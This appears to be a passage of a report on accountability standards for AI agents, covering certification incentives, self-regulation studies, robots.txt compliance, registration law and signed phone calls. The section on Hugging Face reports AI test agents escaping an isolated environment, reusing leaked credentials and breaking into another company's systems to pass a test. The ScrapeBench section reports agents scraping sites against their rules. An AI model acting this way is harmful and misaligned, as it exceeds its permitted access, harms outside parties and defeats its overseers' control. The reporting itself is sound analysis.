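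Companies may also wait to see which standard wins, since a shop that builds for the losing one has to pay to build again. Competition between standards can continue even when everyone expects it to end. In 1997, manufacturers sold 56K modems, then the fastest way to go online over an ordinary telephone line, in two incompatible versions. *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) found that internet providers were less likely to adopt a version the more of their competitors had adopted it. They apparently valued being different from competitors more than being compatible with them. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, approved a common standard in 1998. Payment companies and networks might similarly prefer an agent scheme that their rivals don't offer.

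### When rivalry does less harm

A second standard adds almost no burden for a shop if another company handles it. Cloudflare or Akamai could check several kinds of identifier and give the shop one answer. Email works a little like this. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes for the sender's domain, so Gmail never had to choose between the two methods.

A gateway can also translate between formats. A company might use OAuth tokens internally and have its gateway add a Web Bot Auth signature to requests that leave its network. But if a request doesn't include Ana's spending limit, the gateway can't supply it. Translating a signed message also usually breaks the original signature, so the shop has to trust the gateway instead of checking the evidence itself.

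Common building blocks avoid some of these problems. Two rival record formats can use the same SCITT log, and a developer can reuse its signing tools for several schemes. Some people also work on several efforts at once, which helps. Henk Birkholz co-wrote the SCITT architecture and helped propose AUDIT, and Rosenberg, of the second AAuth, presented the case for end users at the AUDIT session. The IETF also held a session in March to compare its work with that of other bodies, including the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

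The split over identifying services is therefore fairly harmless. Delegation is a bigger worry because Ana's permission may mean different things in different formats. If one standard can express "one laptop under $600" and another only "may make purchases", accepting both gives Ana the protection of the weaker one.

### Choosing a lenient judge

When several bodies can approve a product, its sponsor can choose the one most likely to approve it. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, users can't judge the product themselves, so they rely on a certifier. Some certifiers put more weight on the sponsor's interests than others do. Approval from a lenient certifier is easier to get but less convincing, so the sponsor chooses the most lenient one that will still persuade users.

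A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this might work for agents. Suppose agents score between 0 and 100 for accountability, with every score equally likely, and only certifiers can see the scores. A certifier with a pass mark of m approves agents whose average score is

(m + 100) / 2

If a shop will treat certified agents well as long as they average at least 60, the developer needs a certifier with a pass mark of at least 20, and will choose one with exactly 20. Because better agents pull up the average, the shop then accepts agents that score between 20 and 60, which it would refuse if it could see their scores.

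Shops may demand less of some developers than of others:

| Developer | Average score the shop requires | Pass mark the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, with customers the shop wants | 55 | 10 |
| Typical | 60 | 20 |
| Unknown | 80 | 60 |
| Unknown, but promises to pay for disputed orders | 70 | 40 |

Lerner and Tirole's model likewise predicts that sponsors with attractive products will use friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. Consistent with this, a study of standards bodies by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) found that bodies more oriented towards sponsors tended to require fewer concessions from them, for example on licensing.

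For agents, this suggests that OpenAI or Google could satisfy most shops by signing requests and keeping their own logs, while a start-up would need a demanding outside certificate. The agents with the most traffic would then face the weakest checks. Early AIUC-1 certificates went to specialists such as ElevenLabs and BlackLine, but this is only weak support for the model because those companies sell to businesses, which often ask for certificates.

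The model also assumes that users know how strict each certifier is. A small shop facing six unfamiliar labels probably won't. If it treats all labels alike, every developer will choose the easiest. With a pass mark of 0, certified agents average 50, which is below the 60 the shop requires, so the shop has no reason to trust any label, even a strict one. A payment company or network could prevent this by publishing a list of certificates it accepts. It would then set the pass mark for everyone and have the same conflicts of interest as any gatekeeper.

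Even well-informed shops will demand only what protects them. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent to handle complaints doesn't choose the agent, so no developer needs a certifier strict enough to satisfy her.

Sponsors can shop for a place to publish a standard, just as they can shop for a certifier. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the result looks official to someone who doesn't know the process. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) warns that discussion by a working group does not make a proposal a standard. A start-up can therefore benefit from some of the IETF's reputation before the IETF has approved anything. Buyers should ask whether a working group has adopted the draft and whether anyone other than its sponsor has implemented it.

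### Should the industry settle on one standard early?

The case for early agreement is strongest for records. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's logging duties for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Companies that build logging systems for that deadline will be reluctant to rebuild them for a standard that arrives in 2030. Agreement would also let supporters of rival designs combine their traffic and pass critical mass together.

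But an early standard can lock in a weak design. The first Wi-Fi standard included an encryption method called WEP. Researchers showed how to break it in 2001, and a replacement was available by 2003, but many shops kept WEP because their equipment already used it. Thieves used a shop's WEP network to break into the retailer TJX, exposing at least 45 million card numbers. The card industry didn't ban WEP completely until 2010.

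The industry could make a similar mistake with agent standards. If it settled now on identifiers for whole programs, before the IETF has resolved how to identify single instances, shops might be stuck with identifiers that don't distinguish between instances. Flanagan also notes that deciding who is liable, preventing attacks and giving agents better service each require different information, and that some purposes may not require identifying the agent. A single early standard for all these purposes could end up requiring all of that information from everyone.

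A standard can also fix one company's design in place. In 2004 an IETF group tried to agree on a way to check which computers could send email for a domain, but it closed that September without agreement after a dispute over Microsoft's patent claims on one of the leading designs. Around the same time, Yahoo and Cisco merged their proposals for signing email into what became DKIM. Companies can agree early if they are willing to give up control, and the first large adopters of an agent standard could support it only if the companies proposing it do so.

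Standards bodies don't always respond to pressure to hurry. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, reports that the IETF reviewed a charter for a group on agent discovery in July but didn't adopt it. The twelve drafts could reflect strong demand or disagreement among the groups that wrote them.

Early agreement would make sense for the parts of a standard that are easy to replace, such as signature formats or where developers publish their complaints addresses. Decisions about what counts as one agent, and what a record of its actions must contain, will shape every system built on the standard, so they are worth testing more, even if this delays adoption.

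### Agreeing on proof instead of format

Mih and colleagues try to get the benefits of agreement without choosing a single format. Their draft divides accountability for an action into four questions. In Ana's case, the questions would be whether her agent had permission to buy, which person authorised this exact order, what the agent did, and whether the software enforcing her limits worked properly. A different company could answer each question, using its own format.

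The draft also defines two levels of proof. At the lower level, the agent or its operator signs a record and keeps it. At the higher level, the operator also registers the record, or just a digital fingerprint of it, with a SCITT log. An outsider can then confirm, without trusting the operator, that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. A bank could demand the higher level from every agent that makes large payments and let each developer choose a format. Developers using different formats would all count towards the same critical mass.

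Mih and colleagues admit that registration proves somebody made a signed claim, but not that the claim is true or that the operator registered everything. If Ana's agent ordered three laptops but recorded one, the log would preserve the false record.

Linking the records takes extra work. Mih and colleagues' first version, in July, required a single formula for computing a fingerprint of each action, so that records of the same order would match. By August they had dropped this requirement and let each format define its own formula. If one record of an order for three laptops lists the quantity before the product and another lists it after, their fingerprints will be completely different. When fingerprints don't match, somebody has to create a signed statement that links them. Five formats could need up to ten kinds of link, which brings back some of the work that a single format would avoid.

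Establishing who authorised an action is also difficult. In the draft's first design, a named person signs the exact action before it happens. That would settle whether Ana wanted three laptops, but she would have to approve every purchase, which encourages the careless clicking that NIST warned about.

As of August, the draft was an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted. One of its contributors had published 27 test cases based on the July version and was waiting for an independent developer to run them. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) proposes a common test method for different kinds of record, but invites discussion in whatever auditing group the IETF eventually creates.

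The tests also return a separate result for each check instead of a single verdict, because a valid signature doesn't prove that an action was allowed. There are five possible results, including "pass", "fail" and "unsupported". These are more accurate than a "trusted" badge, but the shop has to accept or refuse Ana's order in seconds, so its network or payment company will probably have to turn them into a decision.

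## Do adopters do what the standard says?

Suppose the developer of Ana's shopping agent signs up to an accountability standard. Ana benefits only if the developer then keeps proper logs and answers her complaint. A standard can have many adopters and still change very little, for two reasons.

Symbolic adoption means joining a standard for the reputation it brings without changing behaviour. A developer could publish a complaints address and never read the messages, or promise to keep records for a year and delete them after a week, and outsiders would rarely find out.

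The other is adverse selection, in which a badge attracts the companies that least deserve it. A developer with a bad record gains a lot from a badge that makes it look like everyone else, while one with an excellent record gains little because its customers already trust it. If nobody checks, joining also takes less effort for the bad developer, which can skip the work.

### Chemical companies that checked themselves

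The US chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to verify the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

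King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme polluted less. They used the reports that US factories must file with the government on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these firms were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much each facility would normally release given its size and its branch of the industry. A facility that released more than this counted as dirty for its type.

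Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, and so were heavy polluters. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, with faster progress after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

This doesn't prove that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mainly on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that six years of meetings, shared advice and peer pressure produced no visible benefit among members.

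By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Factories with outside auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Like Responsible Care, it covers how a factory manages its pollution and sets no limit on how much it may emit. But a factory must pass an outside audit to get a certificate.

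Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal record, and for the facilities' own choice of whether to get certified. The "weak sword" is the standard's modest system of monitoring and penalties, under which auditors visit but facilities don't have to publish the findings. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without the certificate.

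Other studies have found no relationship between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four of them in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, including one by King, Lenox and a colleague. Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulation is. This makes it risky to expect the same benefit from audits of AI agents, which few regulators watch closely.

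Self-selection could distort the results in either direction. A factory that had already decided to replace its oldest equipment might get certified at the same time, making the certificate appear to cause a drop in pollution that would have happened anyway. Statistical controls for a factory's past can't fully account for its plans. But Nemati (2019) points out that heavily polluting plants may seek certificates to reduce public pressure and inspections, which could hide a real benefit of certification.

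### Websites with privacy seals

In the 2000s, an organisation called TRUSTe certified websites for a fee and gave them a seal to display. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used a list of about half a million popular websites to test whether the seal was a reliable sign that a site was trustworthy.

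Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
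| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal than trustworthy ones, at about 0.38% compared with 0.17%. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. One company with a seal, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without consent.

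TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be a poor sign of trustworthiness, because rejecting 12% of applicants isn't enough if bad sites are much more likely to apply.

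TRUSTe could have objected more convincingly that its privacy rules did not ban spyware and that SiteAdvisor did not test whether sites followed their privacy policies, so many of the 50 sites may have broken no TRUSTe rule. If so, those sites were not cases of symbolic adoption, but a visitor who took the seal as a sign of general honesty would still have been mistaken. A shop could make the same mistake about an agent whose badge covers only its identifier.

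A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the organisation examined them in detail. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate, though with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

### What the contrast says about audits and expulsion

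| Programme | Who checked members | Penalties in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | The members themselves | No expulsions for falling short | Members improved no faster than others |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Weak | Certified US plants cut emissions more, though some studies find no effect |
| TRUSTe | Mostly the members themselves | Two revocations in ten years | Certified sites were worse than average |
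| BBBOnLine's privacy seal | The organisation, before admission | Mainly refusal or delay at the start | Certified sites looked better than average, but the sample was small |

The programmes that relied on self-assessment did worst, which is a good reason to want outside checks. There is less evidence on expulsion, because none of these programmes expelled enough members to show its effect. King and Lenox suspect that penalties matter, and compare the chemical industry with American nuclear power. The nuclear operators' own institute inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which shut one plant down. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial checks, often by third parties.

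Self-selection matters less for some purposes than for others. Ana only needs to know whether agents with a badge are safer, whether or not the badge made them so. Edelman's comparison addresses that kind of question directly. A government deciding whether to promote a standard needs to know whether joining changes behaviour. The ISO 14001 studies are more useful for that, despite their weaknesses.

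### The White House commitments of 2023

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration had no auditor. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no criteria based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, and two of them separately scored every company on every criterion. The two agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

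The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Companies averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government as promised.

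All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. The highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no sound or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

A company could keep its commitments and still score low, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. The scores can't show whether signing changed anything, since there is no comparison with companies that didn't sign or with the signatories' earlier behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's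 existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, self-selection favoured the better companies here, unlike in the chemical industry.

The vague wording was itself a problem, because companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams but nobody had said what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months. For agents, an auditor could test a promise to "keep a record of every purchase for 13 months" but not one to "keep appropriate records."

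### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that bots should not fetch, is among the most widely adopted voluntary standards on the web. In a November 2026 study of 1,895 popular websites, 96% had the file. But it can't stop bots from fetching the listed pages. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes replacing it with a system of consent and payment, calls it a preference signal "being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

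Most of the regular figures on compliance come from TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots and so benefits if bots look badly behaved. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the share in an earlier count. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30%, according to Digiday, with ChatGPT the worst offender. For Europe in the first half of 2026, TollBit put the figure at about 15% for page fetchers, which retrieve a page when a user asks for it. This lower figure isn't evidence of improvement, because it covers only one region and one kind of bot.

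PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* explains that TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the bot's operator says about its policy. If Perplexity is right that robots.txt doesn't bind a bot acting for a particular person, many of these requests broke no rule. A similar dispute over meaning weakened Do Not Track, and an accountability standard would need to settle such disputes in advance.

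Liu et al. (2025) set up their own websites to test seven AI crawlers and got a more reassuring result, as six respected the file. This is compatible with TollBit's figures, because a few bots may make most of the forbidden requests. If six compliant bots make 100 requests each and a seventh makes 300 forbidden ones, a third of all requests break the rules.

Agents built on general-purpose models may need more than a published rule. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, told six AI agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the front pages of 1,626 websites that prohibit it in robots.txt or their terms of service. An agent complied if it didn't fetch the content. With a plain instruction, five of the six almost never complied, and the sixth, Grok, did so 11% of the time. The researchers then varied the instruction:

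| Agent's model | Compliance when told to follow the site's rules, with their text supplied and a legal warning | Compliance when told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 12% |
| Grok 4.2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 14% | 2% |

Claude's 99.7% is weak evidence that it follows websites' rules. When told to ignore the rules, it also refused on 98.5% of the 269 websites in the study that had no prohibition, so it was reacting to the instruction rather than to the website's rules. Agents that looked up the rules themselves still often broke them. In a separate test with 180 people, participants complied about as rarely as the agents and turned down far more of the permitted requests than the agents did.

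The results probably exaggerate how often finished products would break robots.txt. For 63% of the prohibited sites, the ban appeared only in the terms of service, which are much harder for software to interpret. The models also used a simple tool for fetching pages, whereas a developer can build one that reads robots.txt first and stops if the page is off limits. A check built into the tool doesn't depend on how a user words a request, so a standard would do better to require one than to rely on the model to check.

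### Cloudflare tests conduct separately

A website can hold a bot to robots.txt only if it knows who runs the bot. Some of the violations counted against ChatGPT could come from other bots that falsely identified themselves as ChatGPT. Signed requests would let websites verify who runs a bot, but a bot that signs correctly can still fetch pages that robots.txt forbids.

Cloudflare's experience with Perplexity shows why a network needs to check for undeclared crawlers as well as verify declared ones. Perplexity's declared crawler was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, but verification had established only who ran that crawler. In August 2025, after discovering that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers, Cloudflare took the company off the list and added rules against the undeclared crawlers.

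On 16 October 2026 Cloudflare introduced a system that continuously evaluates verified bots. It measures whether a bot honours site preferences, including robots.txt and the 429 response code, which a website sends to a visitor that has made too many requests. A bot that honours the code slows down or stops. Because Cloudflare handles its customers' traffic, it can compare each site's preferences with what the bot did next.

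The most obvious penalty for failing is losing verified status, as Perplexity did. That status matters less than it used to. Cloudflare once let all verified bots through automatically, but under its 2026 rules a bot's category determines whether it gets in, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. The checks are less than two months old, so it is too early to tell whether they change how bots behave.

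They are also narrow, since Ana's agent could have respected robots.txt, stayed within every request limit, and still ordered three laptops. To test the rest of an accountability standard, an auditor could place orders through an agent, as a mystery shopper would, and ask the developer for the records six months later. The auditor could also file a complaint and see whether anyone replied.

### Strict rules or many members?

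Honest companies also have to pay for outside checks, so strict rules deter some that would have passed. Lax rules admit so many bad companies that membership is weak evidence of good conduct. BBBOnLine's privacy seal program, which vetted applicants carefully, had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it soon stopped accepting new applicants. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006.

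In an invented example of the trade-off, 70 of 100 developers are careful and 30 are careless. A badge is worth $100,000 a year to each careless developer because it hides a bad record. Its value to careful developers is spread evenly from zero to $100,000. It is worth nothing to those that every shop already trusts. Applicants pay for their own checks. Careful developers always pass, and a careless one that fails gets no badge.

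| | Self-assessment | Light audit | Strict audit | Strict automated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each applicant | $10,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Careless applicants caught | None | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Careful members | 63 | 42 | 21 | 56 |
| Careless members | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of members who are careful | 68% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

With self-assessment, nearly everyone joins, and a shop that insisted on the badge would get a careful developer slightly less often than one that picked at random (68% of the time instead of 70%). The light audit is only slightly more informative, because a careless developer who pays $40,000 to apply has a 50% chance of getting a badge worth $100,000 and so still expects to gain.

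The strict audit keeps careless developers out, since a one-in-ten chance of the badge isn't worth $70,000, but it also loses 49 of the 70 careful ones. If all developers had equal traffic, the remaining 21 would fall short of the one-third of traffic needed for critical mass in the earlier worked example. Developers that can choose their certifier will also tend to avoid the strict one.

Cheaper checks would ease the problem. In the last column, an automated check is as hard to fool as the strict audit but costs much less, and membership rises to 56 with no careless members. Cloudflare's system runs this kind of check for the few rules that software can test.

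A bigger reward would also help, but only if the checks are already good. Suppose a card network gives better terms to developers with the badge, making the badge worth $50,000 more to every developer. Under the strict audit, membership rises from 21 to 56 and careless developers still stay away. Under self-assessment, all 100 developers join, so shops can't use the badge to tell careful developers from careless ones. A gatekeeper should therefore make sure a standard's checks work before making the standard a condition of access.

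The example assumes that the badge's value stays fixed, but shops should eventually stop trusting a badge that means nothing. Edelman's data suggest that this can take years. The share of TRUSTe's certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006, while the number of certified sites hardly changed. Edelman argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse sites then benefited from it while customers were slow to notice. The early figures may be too low, however, because Edelman judged sites by their behaviour at the time of the study, not when they held the seal.

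A standard could offer two levels, an easy one for agents that browse and an audited one for agents that spend large sums. The Better Business Bureau did something similar when it ran a reliability seal alongside its privacy seal. The reliability seal had lighter checks and about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. Shoppers had to notice which logo was on the page and know what it meant, whereas an agent could present its level in a form that the shop's software reads automatically.

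## What can a voluntary standard not reach without law?

Strict, cheap checks make a badge more trustworthy, but the badge affects only developers that want it and people who look for it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect a public registry of agents to attract many users without compulsion, because anyone who extends credit or signs a long contract wants to know whom to pursue if the deal goes wrong. But they describe four situations in which this demand won't be enough, and conclude that the law will eventually have to require registration.

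### Strangers, liars and people who prefer not to know

A business can refuse to deal with an untraceable agent, but some people affected by agents never get that choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to ask for an identifier beforehand, and neither does a tenant whose landlord uses an agent to handle complaints.

A company that sets conditions for using its services can protect strangers from an agent that needs those services to reach them. An agent that makes scam calls needs a telephone company, and Google's rules for bulk email protected people who had never heard of the senders. But a drone can damage a neighbour's roof without using any such service. The company also needs a reason to impose conditions. Gmail may lose users if their inboxes fill with spam, but a telephone company can earn money from the scam calls it carries.

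An agent can lie about its identity, and signatures don't stop one that has a stolen key or passes as a human. Legal penalties for deception would probably work best on established companies, which have money and a reputation to lose. Developers whose agents pose as ordinary browsers, for example, would probably stop if that were an offence, but fraudsters who expect to stay hidden would have less to fear.

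When both sides of a deal want secrecy, neither will demand an identifier from the other. Arbel and colleagues mention buyers of illegal goods, money launderers, and platforms willing to host AI-generated content without asking questions. A card network that both sides depend on could demand an identifier, but the two sides can switch to cryptocurrency. The law is also hard to enforce against such deals, but police can seize servers and prosecutors can bring charges, as they did against the founder of Silk Road, an anonymous online drug market.

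The remaining problem is businesses that mean no harm but would rather not check the agents they deal with. Checking costs money and may turn customers away, and a shop that never asked can say it didn't know. A condition of access could be the most effective remedy. If a card network made shops bear the loss on orders from agents they hadn't checked, failing to check would become expensive without any new law. However, this penalty wouldn't affect a discussion forum that ignores harassment by agents, because the forum takes no card payments.

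### A duty to register and a duty to check

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law require any agent that takes economically significant actions to have a valid registration and to show a credential when it deals with others. Businesses and platforms would have to check the credential, much as banks must verify their customers. Those that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented a false credential could face civil and criminal penalties.

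Agents would register through a new kind of company, an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The registry, like the one Hadfield and colleagues proposed, could show shops an agent's spending limit without normally revealing its owner's name.

Under this proposal, people shopping for themselves would face no new checks. That will be hard while shops can't tell agents from people, because a shop liable for every unregistered agent it serves may start testing all its customers.

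Registration also doesn't guarantee compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to register before the law required it. But limited liability normally means that owners risk only what they have put into the A-corp. If an A-corp with $500 in its account causes a $2,700 loss, the victim knows whom to sue but may recover only $500. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have left a company with too little money, but compulsory insurance would be more dependable.

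### Agents with no company behind them

A duty to register is hardest to enforce against people who run agents on their own hardware. They can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can even remove its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of a public OpenAI model from which community members stripped most of the guardrails. If a developer trained such a model always to identify itself, users could probably remove that behavior too.

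When someone runs an agent on their own computer, there is no deployer, so only the owner can keep its logs and answer complaints about it. Some owners will do this to keep their access to services. A bank that accepts large payments only from identified agents can apply that rule whether the model runs in a data centre or on a home computer. But the rule doesn't affect an agent that logs in with its owner's password or breaks into the bank's systems.

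A law could require whoever runs an agent to register it, as car owners must register their cars. Police would still have to find that person, but failure to register would then be much easier to prove than responsibility for everything the agent had done.

Governments could instead try to restrict the publication of weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Even a lawful ban couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, and it could take useful tools away from the victims of attacks.

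### Would identifiers have helped Hugging Face?

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. In July 2026, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. When staff tried to analyse the log with commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests because the log contained real attack code, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

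Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and carried out the attack, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and had gone looking for material that would help them pass. A later technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence:

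| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents exploit a flaw in an internal software store and reach the public internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
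| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect the incidents |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

An identifier for use on outside websites would probably have made little difference. OpenAI had no reason to give these agents one, because it didn't intend them to reach Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials and passed commands through public services, and an agent that is breaking in has no reason to sign its requests. If Hugging Face had required every user to sign requests with a private key, the 14 exposed credentials would have been useless by themselves. But the agents might have opened new accounts, and they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software.

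Identifiers could have been more useful inside OpenAI, where many research agents shared one credential for the internal software store, so they were harder to tell apart. But on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same type of test, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the testing. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the escape. A better identifier wouldn't have helped much, because the company knew which test was responsible and let it continue.

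Records did help trace the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and an outside storage account that the agents had used, and OpenAI had preserved files from that account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face might have traced the attack from the hostname alone, but cooperation, which a criminal would not have offered, made it quicker.

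Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough, and that the law should require incident reports and allow investigations. In this case, OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection, so a duty to report attacks on others would have saved little time. A duty to report the events of 5 July might have brought outside scrutiny before the agents escaped, but only if someone had acted within three days.

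### Signed telephone calls

American telephone companies have worked under a duty to register and check for several years. Scammers often fake the number that appears on a victim's phone. Industry bodies wrote a standard called STIR/SHAKEN to make this harder, and a 2019 law directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require it on internet-based telephone networks by 30 June 2021, with extensions for some companies. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works:

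1. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed token containing the caller's number, the company's name and a grade.
2. The token travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call.

An A grade means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.

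More than five years after the deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. The share arriving signed rose from 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (TransNexus, 2025) to 54.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026). These figures come from companies that use TransNexus' software, so they may not represent the whole network. TNS (2026), another supplier, found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

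A call may start with a valid signature and lose it on the way. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two telecoms trade associations, mainly blame older equipment, which can't carry the signature. The FCC has proposed giving operators of older networks two years to upgrade or use a substitute, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through old equipment to hide that they signed them.

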